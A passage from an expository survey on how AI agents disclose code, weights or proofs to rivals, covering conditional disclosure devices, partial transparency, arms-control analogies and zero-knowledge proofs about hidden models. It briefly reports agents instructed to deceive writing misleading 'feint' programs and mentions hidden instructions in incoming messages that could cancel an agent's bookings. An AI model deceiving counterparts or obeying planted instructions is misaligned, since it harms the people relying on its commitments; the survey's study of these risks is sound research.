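
### Language models as readers

Language models can predict what a program will do without finding a proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's work both use them as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. The table gives more results from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, described earlier. It shows how often four of the models correctly predicted whether a strategy would cooperate when they reasoned step by step. "Masked" code has no comments and uninformative class names, and "scrambled" code has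 random strings in place of all names.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Scrambling the names barely affected the two strong readers but lowered the two small models' scores by 13.3 and 9.5 points. The gap between o4-mini and Qwen grew from 12.5 points to 18.6. A skilled agent can therefore reveal all its code but scramble the names, making it harder for a weak rival to read with little risk of confusing a strong one.

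Weak readers do much better when they reason step by step instead of answering at once. On the original code, this raised the accuracy of Mistral Small, another small model, from 40.2% to 79.7%. All the models did worse on strategies with random choices. Even the best model was wrong on about one program in eight, which is too often for an agent that stakes a large deal on a single reading.

In the ten-round experiment described earlier, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents wrote programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on the record of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the code became simpler as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In the Coin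 Game, it became more complex for most of the rounds. Feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead whoever read them, were common only among agents told to deceive.

Every agent ran on the same model, Kimi-K2, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one side reads code better. The Core War contest comes closer to showing this because it matched different models against each other, and only GPT-5 gained from open code.

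### Helping the weaker reader

An agent that is weaker at reading code can require its rival to supply a proof that the disclosed code keeps the agreement, then check the proof with a program it trusts. Finding a proof can take a very long search, but checking one is fast. Critch and colleagues note that if the right proof is the first string DupocBot tries, its search ends almost at once. The weaker agent doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. For example, language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines behind Duclaux and colleagues' results, and a proof checker verified every theorem.

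The weak agent still has to check that the theorem covers everything it cares about. Levine describes a tool that produces a correct proof of a weaker statement than its user intended, and a rival could do this on purpose. But reading one theorem is much easier than reading a whole program. The larger obstacle is that nobody can yet supply such proofs for a large neural network.

Both sides can also delegate the deal to short programs written to be easy to read. If the weaker side can fully understand these delegates, the stronger side gains little from its extra skill. The weaker side should set the length limit and the programming language, or write the program itself and have both sides submit it. Each side can then check that the texts match, as CliqueBot does, which takes no skill. The Coin Game results suggest that some tasks need more complicated programs than these. The weaker side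 also needs assurance that its rival's delegate really controls what the rival does.

If two agents disclose their code in stages, the weaker reader can stop as soon as it no longer understands what it is getting. This limits its losses, but the stronger reader still learns more from each stage when both disclose equal amounts, so the weaker reader should ask its rival to go first and to disclose more at each stage.

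Shared inspection tools can narrow the gap in skill. Critch and colleagues imagine two organisations that inspect each other thoroughly and attach the records to a joint statement. Each can then conclude from the statement that the other will cooperate. Software agents could similarly agree on a public language model or proof checker, or use a neutral inspector. Using the rival's tool is riskier, because the rival may have built it to miss something.

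A shared tool helps the weaker side check promises, but the stronger side can still study the disclosed code in private with better tools. Encryption may not prevent this if the stronger side can break it. The weaker side is safest if it asks for proofs and discloses only a small delegate in return.

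## Disclosing only on conditions, or only in part

An agent can limit its exposure without refusing to disclose. It can disclose only to a rival that has bound itself in return, or it can reveal some of its workings and keep the rest private.

### A weak point that comes with the proof

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 doesn't. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. It could let inspectors in to assess its army, but they would find the weak point too.

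Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. A strong country 2 wins 60% of the time and a weak one 30%, so war is worth 50 to a strong country 2 and 20 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 50, country 2 accepts either way, and country 1 keeps 50. If it offers 20, only a weak country 2 accepts. Country 1 then keeps 80 if country 2 is weak and fights a war worth 30 to it if country 2 is strong, for an average of 65. So it offers 20, and a strong country 2 goes to war, which destroys 20 that the two could have shared. Country 1 does better by offering 20 than 50 whenever it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below 60%.

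Country 1 can also launch a sneak attack on the weak point, whether or not there is a war. If it attacks the right place, it gains 5 and country 2 loses 15, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 10. It would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it attacks only if it knows where the weak point is.

### Why the usual pressure to disclose fails

Economists would normally expect the strong country to open up. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces this expectation to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Suppose sellers can prove how good their products are. The best sellers do so, and buyers conclude that anyone who stays silent has something worse to sell. The next-best sellers then gain by proving their quality too, and this process, called unraveling, continues until buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst product.

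If country 2 had no weak point, the same thing would happen. A strong country 2 that proved its strength would get an offer of 50, which is what war is worth to it, so it would lose nothing by disclosing. Country 1 would then infer that a silent country 2 was weak.

With the weak point, a strong country 2 that discloses gets an offer of 50 and then loses 15 to a sneak attack. War without disclosure is worth 50 to it, so it stays silent. Country 1 learns nothing from this silence, and the war goes ahead.

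*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a study of what company managers tell investors, gives an exact condition for unraveling. Full disclosure can be an equilibrium only if nobody does worse by disclosing, after costs, than by letting others assume the worst. In the war example, the cost is exposure of the weak point, and better peace terms might not make up for it. If the countries split the savings from peace evenly, a strong country 2 would get 60, but the attack would reduce that to 45. It would disclose only if it would lose less than 10 from the attack, which is its share of what peace saves. An agent with a damaging flaw and little to gain from the deal therefore has good reason to keep its code private even if it means to cooperate, so a rival shouldn't treat its refusal as proof of bad intent.

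*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the paper, attributes the failure to the all-or-nothing inspection. If country 2 could prove its strength without showing the weak point, unraveling would resume and there would be no war. This version compares country 2 to a neural network without cleanly separated modules, so sharing its weights to prove one thing may expose something a rival can exploit.

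### A device that discloses only to its match

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each player hand its decisions to a device that can examine the other players' devices. If all the other devices are the agreed ones, the device discloses its owner's private information and then carries out the agreed action. If one player has submitted a different device, it discloses nothing to that player and punishes it. The device checks which devices the others have submitted, not what those devices will do, so the players don't get stuck waiting for each other to disclose first.

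In the war example, country 2's device could disclose on the condition that country 1's device will offer 55 to a strong country and 20 to a weak one, and will never attack the weak point. The table lists country 1's payoff first.

| | Country 2 is strong | Country 2 is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | 30, 50 (war) | 80, 20 |
| **Unconditional disclosure** | 55, 35 | 85, 5 |
| **Disclosure between matching devices** | 45, 55 | 80, 20 |

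Compared with no disclosure, country 1's average rises from 65 to 69.5, a strong country 2 gains 5, and a weak one loses nothing. A weak country 2 would like to pose as strong and get 55, but country 1's device gives it that only if it proves it is strong. In an earlier model by Forges, players could make conditional commitments but couldn't prove their private information. That model could sustain only deals in which nobody gained by lying.

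DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff some equilibrium can sustain. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan, which may draw on everyone's private information, produces them. They must also be "interim individually rational". This means that for each player j, the others have a punishment τ₋ⱼ that would leave j no better off than the plan does, whatever j's private information tⱼ turns out to be:

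xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max over aⱼ of E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ₋ⱼ) | tⱼ], for every tⱼ.

Here xⱼ is j's payoff under the plan, aⱼ is any action j might take in response to the punishment, and t is all players' private information. "Interim" means that players know their own private information but not each other's. The punishers can use what they have told one another, but j must not know it, so the devices disclose nothing to a player that deviates.

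By the theorem, the devices can sustain exactly the payoffs that meet both conditions. To see that they can sustain all of these, suppose everyone submits the agreed device. The devices all disclose, so they have the information they need to carry out the plan. If j submits a different device, the others still disclose to each other, but not to j, and they punish j. By the second condition, j gains nothing. Conversely, no equilibrium can give j less than it could secure against every punishment, because j could instead submit a device that ignored the others and played its best response.

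The second condition is weak. Country 2 can hurt country 1 most by fighting whatever the offer, which leaves country 1 with 51 on average. The devices can therefore sustain deals that give country 1 less than the 65 it averages without them. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the deal, country 2 gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war, and country 1 would average 61 with the numbers used here. The countries still have to bargain over which deal to build into their devices.

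Conditional disclosure can also help when nobody has a weak point. In an example from the 2022 paper, two firms bid in an auction where both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. Each firm's value for the good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and a firm that values the good at 0.8 expects to gain 0.32. With matching devices, both disclose, the firm with the lower value bids nothing, and the other wins with a token bid. The same firm then expects to gain almost 0.64.

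### Running the device as a program

A device that requires an exact match is as brittle as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also write a program that responds to the other program's behavior. It extends Oesterheld's 2019 program, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Without the ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's version simulates both whether the other side would disclose and how it would act. All the programs read the same random signal so that copies stop simulating at the same time.

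The occasional unconditional cooperation leaves the program slightly open to exploitation. If ū is the largest payoff in the game, a player that submits a different program can gain at most

δ = ū[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1].

With ε at 1%, this is about 2% of ū. A smaller ε reduces the possible gain but makes the simulations longer. They are sure to end only when the signal comes up at two successive levels, which takes about 10,000 levels on average at an ε of 1%. The number of calls grows exponentially with depth, so nobody could run the program as written at that setting, though it shows that conditional disclosure is possible in principle. The program also discloses unconditionally with probability ε, so a cheat occasionally learns the weak point.

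Agents have to share code to check each other's programs, and a rival may be able to read private information in that code before any condition on disclosure applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information separate from the code for the strategy, so that an agent can share only the strategy. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in the same sealed box. The copies would read each other in full and report only the resulting decisions, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more.

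### After the conditions are met

When the devices match, country 1's commitment stops it from attacking, but it still learns where the weak point is. The model ends after one deal, so it leaves out what country 1 might do later, such as attacking once the commitment has lapsed or selling the location to a third country. In the example, a strong country 2 gains 5 from the deal and would lose 15 in an attack, so it should refuse if it thinks the chance that country 1 will eventually attack is more than one in three. For a software agent, the weak point might be a phrase that makes it misjudge offers. An agent that can't repair the flaw needs its rival's commitment to last as long as the agent stays in use.

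The devices also require each side to recognise the other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks could do this unless their developers coordinated, and they acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for the scheme. An agent that can leave the weak point out of its disclosure avoids these problems.

### What partial disclosure has to reveal

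In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program it might be facing. The belief depends on the program the opponent submitted but may not identify it. By their theorem on undetectable deviations, such a signal adds no stable outcomes to the ordinary game if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees.

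In any stable outcome, A and B must each be playing a best response to the other's action. Otherwise one of them, say A, could earn more by acting differently while B's action stayed the same. A could then submit a program that takes the better action but looks the same to B. B's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so A would gain, and the outcome would not be stable.

Since the argument applies to each player separately, one opaque player is enough to prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma (again leaving aside players who randomise over programs). That player defects in every stable outcome, so the other does better to defect too, however transparent it is. An agent that publishes 99% of its code is still opaque in this sense if the remaining 1% can override the rest, because its rival can't rely on anything in the published part.

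### How much information cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency in a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, including DupocBot. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 1. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, fully identifying the opponent takes 3 bits.

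They compared two kinds of signal. With a behavioural signal, programs look alike if they take the same actions against most opponents. With a textual signal, they look alike if only a few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. The table adds to the few thresholds given earlier. It shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium, for each level of confidence that programs required before cooperating.

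| Confidence required | Behavioural signal | Textual signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural signal, where they cycled without settling. At 80% confidence with the behavioural signal, the switch from defection to cooperation came between 47% and 48% transparency. A revealer that discloses slightly too little may therefore expose itself and get no cooperation in return.

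Textual signals worked better for trusting programs and worse for cautious ones, perhaps because programs with nearly the same text, such as DupocBot and CupodBot, can act in opposite ways.

These percentages are weak evidence of how much of a real agent's code a rival needs to see. Both players knew the full list of eight short programs, whereas a real rival could be running almost anything. The results also assume one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold at each level of confidence.

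### How a cautious program becomes exploitable

DupocBot loses its protection against defectors when it receives only a belief about which program its opponent is. It then looks for a proof that each possible program would cooperate, and adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds one. If it requires 80% confidence and the total is 85%, it cooperates. Each proof is correct, but the actual opponent may be among the other 15%.

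The proofs also assume that each candidate knows exactly which program it is facing. In the actual game, the opponent has only a belief too, and it may act differently as a result. A rival that knew the threshold could also write a defector that resembled the cooperative programs closely enough to pass. Requiring certainty would keep most such rivals out, but in these experiments programs then cooperated only with full transparency.

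### Disclosing only a similarity score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* goes further and gives each agent, in place of the code, a single number measuring how differently the two agents make the current decision. In one of its examples, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

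If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so A's agent defects whenever the noise exceeds 0.8, which happens 20% of the time. B's agent also observes the gap and defects whenever the noise exceeds 0.9, which happens 10% of the time. A gains 0.2 on average from its own defections and loses 0.3 from B's, so its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

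With a suitable measure of difference, such a signal can sustain every outcome that full transparency can, even if it is a single bit meaning "same" or "different". It can also rule out some unfair deals. In symmetric games like this one, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if, among other conditions, the measure treats both players alike and rates copies as most similar. Full transparency does not rule out such deals, and in this game it can sustain one that gives one side 1.2 and the other 3.6.

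The researchers also trained neural networks on a more complex version of the game, in which each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both defect. When they trained two networks only to respond to each other, all 26 runs ended in defection or close to it. When they first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, a little over half of the possible gain from mutual defection to full cooperation.

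A similarity score doesn't reveal weak points directly, but it can help a rival find them. If the rival learns that the other agent is nearly identical to its own, it can search its own agent for flaws and expect the other to share many of them. The score is safest when it compares only how the agents decide in this deal and someone both sides trust computes it.

### What to show and what to hide

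Together, these results suggest that a revealer should disclose what binds its behaviour in the deal and nothing that would help a rival attack it. The rival needs some assurance about any component that the revealer could secretly change to break the agreement. Revealing other components adds exposure without adding trust.

Suppose a shipping company's agent promises to hold cargo space for a partner. The partner needs to know how the agent allocates space and whether anything can override a booking. It doesn't need to see the agent's fuel forecasts or the prices it would accept from other customers. The code that reads incoming messages is a harder case. The partner has a reason to inspect it, because a hidden instruction there could cancel the booking, but an attacker would also look there for flaws. The company could rewrite the agent so that this code can't touch confirmed bookings,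 disclose the code only to a partner that has bound itself not to exploit it, or prove that the code can't cancel a confirmed booking without revealing the code itself.

### The same problem in arms control

Governments have long faced the same choice about how much to show weapons inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the difficulty of this choice is the main reason arms control agreements are rare. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could gain by breaking the agreement and attacking. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

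Their model makes the first requirement exact. In each period, a state can spend k on a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. Let S be the total value the deal creates, G the gain from becoming armed compared with the deal collapsing, and δ the weight on the next period's payoffs. A deal can deter cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

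The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 1, λ is 10%, and future payoffs count in full. The deal then needs at least a 22% chance of detection in each period. If satellites and spies provide a 30% chance, the states can make a deal without inspections. If they provide only 10%, inspectors have to supply the rest, and the deal depends on what else the inspectors would see.

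Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three cases, which they estimate account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq had no weapons programmes to hide but expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other countries unsure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they judged the risk mild.

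Historical cases can't isolate one cause as an experiment could, and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object to these deals largely because the other side refuses the inspections that would reassure them. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman later gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

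Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, considers the trade-off more serious for countries with relatively small nuclear forces, such as those in South Asia. A country with hundreds of missiles can reveal where a few are and still deter an attack, but one with ten can't spare many. Similarly, an agent that depends on one model has more to lose from an exposed flaw than one that can switch to another.

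The most successful arms control agreement between the world wars limited the construction of large warships, a limit that rivals could verify through espionage without inspections. Agents can likewise choose promises that a rival can check from outside. For example, a buyer that pays into escrow before delivery doesn't need to show the code that would have decided whether to pay. When a promise requires inspection, a software agent is in one way more exposed than a military base, because an inspector can copy what it sees. But the agent's designers can limit how much an inspector has to see to check one promise by choosing which parts to keep together.

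## Zero-knowledge proofs about hidden code and weights

Iraq and Britain resisted inspections because inspectors would see more than what they came to check. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by letting a revealer convince an inspector that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. For example, the shipping company's agent could prove that its message-reading code can't cancel a confirmed booking while keeping the code private.

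Such a proof has three defining properties. Completeness means an honest revealer can convince the inspector of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest revealer has only a tiny chance of convincing the inspector of a false one. Zero knowledge means the inspector could have generated everything it sees without the revealer's help, so it learns only that the statement is true.

### Marbles and warheads

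Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). The revealer has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without disclosing the number. It prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to confirm that the two buckets in each pair match. The revealer then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and the inspector counts the total in each bucket.

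If each bag holds 7 marbles and each bucket already held 41,386, the inspector counts 41,393 in each bucket. Bags of 12 and buckets of 41,381 would have given the same totals, so the inspector learns almost nothing about how many marbles each bag holds. If the bags instead hold 7 and 5, the revealer can cheat by preparing one uneven pair of buckets, with two extra marbles in the bucket meant for the smaller bag. This works only if the inspector leaves that pair uncounted, which happens one time in ten. If the inspector demands six rounds, the chance of cheating successfully in all of them is one in a million.

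A country can use the same idea to prove to an inspector that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Neutrons pass through the warhead, and detectors on the far side count them. Those counts would expose the design, so the country preloads each detector with enough counts to bring a genuine warhead's total to a fixed figure, say 1,200. If a genuine warhead lets 500 neutrons reach a detector, the country preloads 700. The inspector then sees about 1,200 everywhere, which is what a detector with no preload would show with nothing in the beam. The inspector also has a reference warhead known to be genuine, and randomly chooses which preloaded detectors go behind which warhead. If the country prepares detectors to suit a fake, they may end up behind the reference warhead and show the wrong total.

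The same three researchers calculated in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) that this would detect missing material while revealing nothing. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested it on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Three of four altered patterns stood out clearly, but the fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, was borderline. They also calculated that if a single test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, a host that presents nine fakes alongside the reference would escape detection in 19% of single rounds, though more rounds reduce this chance.

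The scheme has two weak points. The inspector has to get a genuine reference warhead, perhaps from a missile in service. The design also stays secret only if the host follows the protocol, because a wrong preload leaves traces of the design in the totals.

### A proof in numbers

Software can do the same with arithmetic. The Schnorr protocol (1991), surveyed in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026), lets the revealer prove that it knows a secret exponent. In this small example, all results are modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so exponents count only modulo 11. The revealer's secret is 7. Since 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23, the revealer publishes 13.

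1. The revealer picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The inspector picks a random challenge, say 3.
3. The revealer answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The inspector checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both are 8 modulo 23.

An honest revealer always passes, because both sides of the check equal 2 raised to the power 4 + 3 × 7.

A revealer that doesn't know the secret can answer at most one of the 11 possible challenges, because anyone who can answer two after sending the same 16 can compute the secret. Suppose the second challenge is 5. The right answer is 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. The two answers differ by 3 and the two challenges by 2. Dividing 3 by 2 modulo 11 gives the secret, 7, since 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3.

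The record of the exchange reveals nothing, because the inspector could have written it alone. It could choose the challenge 3 and the answer 3 first, then work out that the opening number must be 16. If the inspector picks its challenges at random, real records look exactly like invented ones. A cheating revealer can't work backwards this way, because it has to send the opening number before it learns the challenge.

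With numbers this small, anyone can find the 7 by trial and error. In practice, the primes are so large that no known method for ordinary computers can recover the exponent in a feasible time, though a large quantum computer probably could.

### Committing to a hidden price

The revealer can also use exponents to make a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a hidden value. To commit to a 0, it publishes a random power of 2, and to commit to a 1, a random power of 3. If the powers are taken modulo 23, a rival that sees 13 can't tell which bit it hides, because 13 is both 2⁷ and 3⁵. With large primes and randomly chosen bases, the revealer can't find the other exponent, so it can't later pass off a 0 as a 1. A revealer that already had a quantum computer could find that exponent and change the bit, but a rival that gets one years later still can't recover the bit.

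Canetti and colleagues use such commitments to hide a mechanism, the rule a designer uses to turn other people's reports into an outcome, such as who wins an auction and at what price. Designers normally publish the rule to show that they won't change it. But a buyer who knows what the seller believes about demand can infer the seller's costs from its profit-maximizing price. Designers can instead entrust the rule to a go-between, who may leak it. Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a manuscript, and a publisher was supposed to bid without knowing it. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

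In the paper's simplest example, a seller commits to a price bit by bit. Suppose prices run from 0 to 7 and the seller's price is 5, or 101 in binary. The buyer then states the most it would pay. If it says 6, the seller reveals the price and the exponents, the buyer checks them against the commitments, and they trade at 5. The seller can't raise the price to 6 after hearing the buyer's limit, so the buyer has no reason to understate that limit.

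If the buyer says 2, the seller has to prove that its price is at least 3. A three-bit number is at least 3 exactly when its first or second bit is 1 and its first or third bit is 1. The seller proves each "or" by showing that it knows a base-3 exponent for one of the two commitments, without showing which. It runs Schnorr's protocol on both commitments at once and chooses the two challenges itself, which must add up to a number the buyer picks. It can fake one run by fixing that challenge in advance, but the buyer's number then determines the other challenge, which the seller has to answer honestly. The buyer learns only that the price is from 3 to 7.

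With a fixed price, the buyer always does best by stating its true value. In another of the paper's examples, whether honesty is best depends on the seller's hidden numbers, so the seller has to prove it. The seller charges s₁ for a half chance of getting the item and a further s₂ to make it certain. A buyer whose stated value is below 2s₁ gets nothing. Otherwise, it gets the half chance if its stated value is below 2s₂, and the item for certain if not. With s₁ = 50 and s₂ = 30, a buyer who values the item at 90 gets nothing by telling the truth, but by claiming 100 it gets the item for 80 and gains 10. Honesty is always best exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂. The seller proves this inequality without revealing either number, so the buyer knows it can't gain by lying.

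The method extends to any calculation, because the revealer can commit to every intermediate bit and prove that each one follows from earlier ones. With more elaborate cryptography, Canetti and colleagues prove that a designer can commit to and run any mechanism this way, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. If two mechanisms share the proved properties and give the same outcome, an observer with realistic computing power can identify the one in use with probability at most ½ + ε. If the designer announces an outcome that its mechanism doesn't produce, the check fails with probability at least 1 − ε. Making ε smaller adds little work.

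An agent's policy is similar, since it turns what the agent observes into an action, so the paper offers the closest existing theory of how to prove facts about a strategy without revealing it. An earlier version described how players in sequential games can commit to hidden strategies and prove only chosen properties of them.

The general construction also helps agents that are bad at reading code. The revealer commits to a program and proves in zero knowledge that it knows a formal proof of some property of the program. The inspector never sees the program or the formal proof, so a poor code reader can rely on the result as safely as a skilled one if it understands the property.

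Cryptographic commitments don't force anyone to act, though. If the seller announces the wrong price, the buyer finds out, but somebody still has to punish the seller. Without the shared computer of Tennenholtz's model, two strangers would need a substitute, such as a program on a blockchain that releases a payment only when it receives a valid proof. Hiding the price also protects only the seller, because the buyer has to state its limit. Protecting both would require a joint computation on their private inputs.

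### From a model's weights to a proof

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to language models. An inspector can use its protocol to check a hidden model's score on a measure such as how well the model predicts a text or how reliably it refuses harmful requests.

1. The inspector chooses the measure and the range of scores it will accept. The revealer writes the model's architecture and the measure as a circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime. Public lookup tables handle the steps that don't reduce to sums and products.
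2. The revealer rounds the weights to whole numbers and commits to them. It mixes fresh random numbers into the commitment, because otherwise an inspector that suspected particular weights could commit to the same values and compare.
3. Only now does the inspector choose the test texts, so the revealer can't tune the weights to them.
4. The revealer runs the model, commits to the activations and proves that each layer follows from the one before.
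5. The inspector checks that these claims link up from the score back to the text, and accepts if the score is in range.

The sumcheck protocol lets the inspector do far less work than the model by replacing a long sum with a few short checks. Suppose f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and the revealer claims that its values at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11. The revealer sends f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is 5x + 3. The inspector checks that the values of this expression at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. The inspector then picks a random x, say 4, which gives 23. The revealer sends f(4, y) = 8 + 7y, and the inspector checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23. Finally, the inspector picks a random y, say 10, and checks that f(4, 10) equals 8 + 7(10), which is 78.

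If the claimed total is false, the revealer has to send a wrong expression in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the inspector's random choice almost certainly leaves the revealer with another false claim to justify, and the last check exposes it. That check uses one value from a hidden table, and the revealer proves that the value is consistent with its commitment. With 23 variables, this method replaces a sum of more than 8 million terms with 23 short rounds, though with two variables it doesn't reduce the work. Liang and colleagues put the chance of accepting a false score at less than about 1 in 2¹²⁷, under standard assumptions.

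### What the proofs cost

The table compares their system with two older ones. Kaizen proves that a developer carried out a training step correctly, and zkLLM proves that a committed model produced a given output. The zkLLM times come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). Those tests used a consumer graphics card, while Liang and colleagues used a data-centre chip.

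| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| zkLLM | One output | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on chosen text | 1.1 billion | 53 s | 0.4 s |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

For zkLLMPoT, committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model, but the revealer does this only once. Size may not be the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger models, because increasing the parameter count from 0.125 billion to 13 billion multiplied the proving time by only 8.3.

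The zkLLMPoT times, however, are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the results instead of running a complete proof. Each total covers a single pass over 512 tokens, enough for a short exchange of messages but not for a long contract. The time for the slowest part grows with the square of the text's length. The proof is also about the rounded weights, so it applies to the actual deal only if the revealer runs that version there.

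The proof doesn't show how the revealer trained the model. Proving that takes much more computation. At Kaizen's speed, proving a 1,000-step training run would take ten days, even for a network over a thousand times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids this computation by linking a fine-tuned model to a dataset that an authority has signed. For a model with 8 billion parameters, its proofs took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop. But its security definition counts only a forged signature as cheating, which is weaker than showing that training on the dataset produced the weights. Even a full proof of a model's origin would reveal little about what the model will do in a negotiation.

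### Spot checks

Anchuri and colleagues make proofs that need much less computation by checking only a sample of the calculation. The revealer commits to all the activations from a run. The inspector picks a random path through the network, from an output back to the input, and the revealer opens the activations and weights that feed each neuron on the path. The inspector then recalculates those neurons. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12 milliseconds. Producing a zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds.

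The method does not guarantee that a dishonest revealer will be caught. It works well against a revealer that secretly runs a different model, because the activations then differ in many places. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the researchers also tried to forge activations that would match the committed weights, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. But if a revealer alters only one neuron in a layer of N, a random check has at most a 1 in N chance of catching it.

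It also gives up secrecy, since every opened path exposes real weights and activations. The two losses are linked, because to have a 95% chance of catching one altered neuron in a layer, the inspector has to open, on average, 95% of that layer's neurons and the weights that feed them. The method may suit a company that wants to show customers it runs the advertised model and can tolerate revealing small parts of it. Between rivals, it brings back the exposure the proof was supposed to prevent. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the sampled checks in zero knowledge instead of opening them, which would restore secrecy and should still take much less computation than a full proof.

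### Which agent the proof is about

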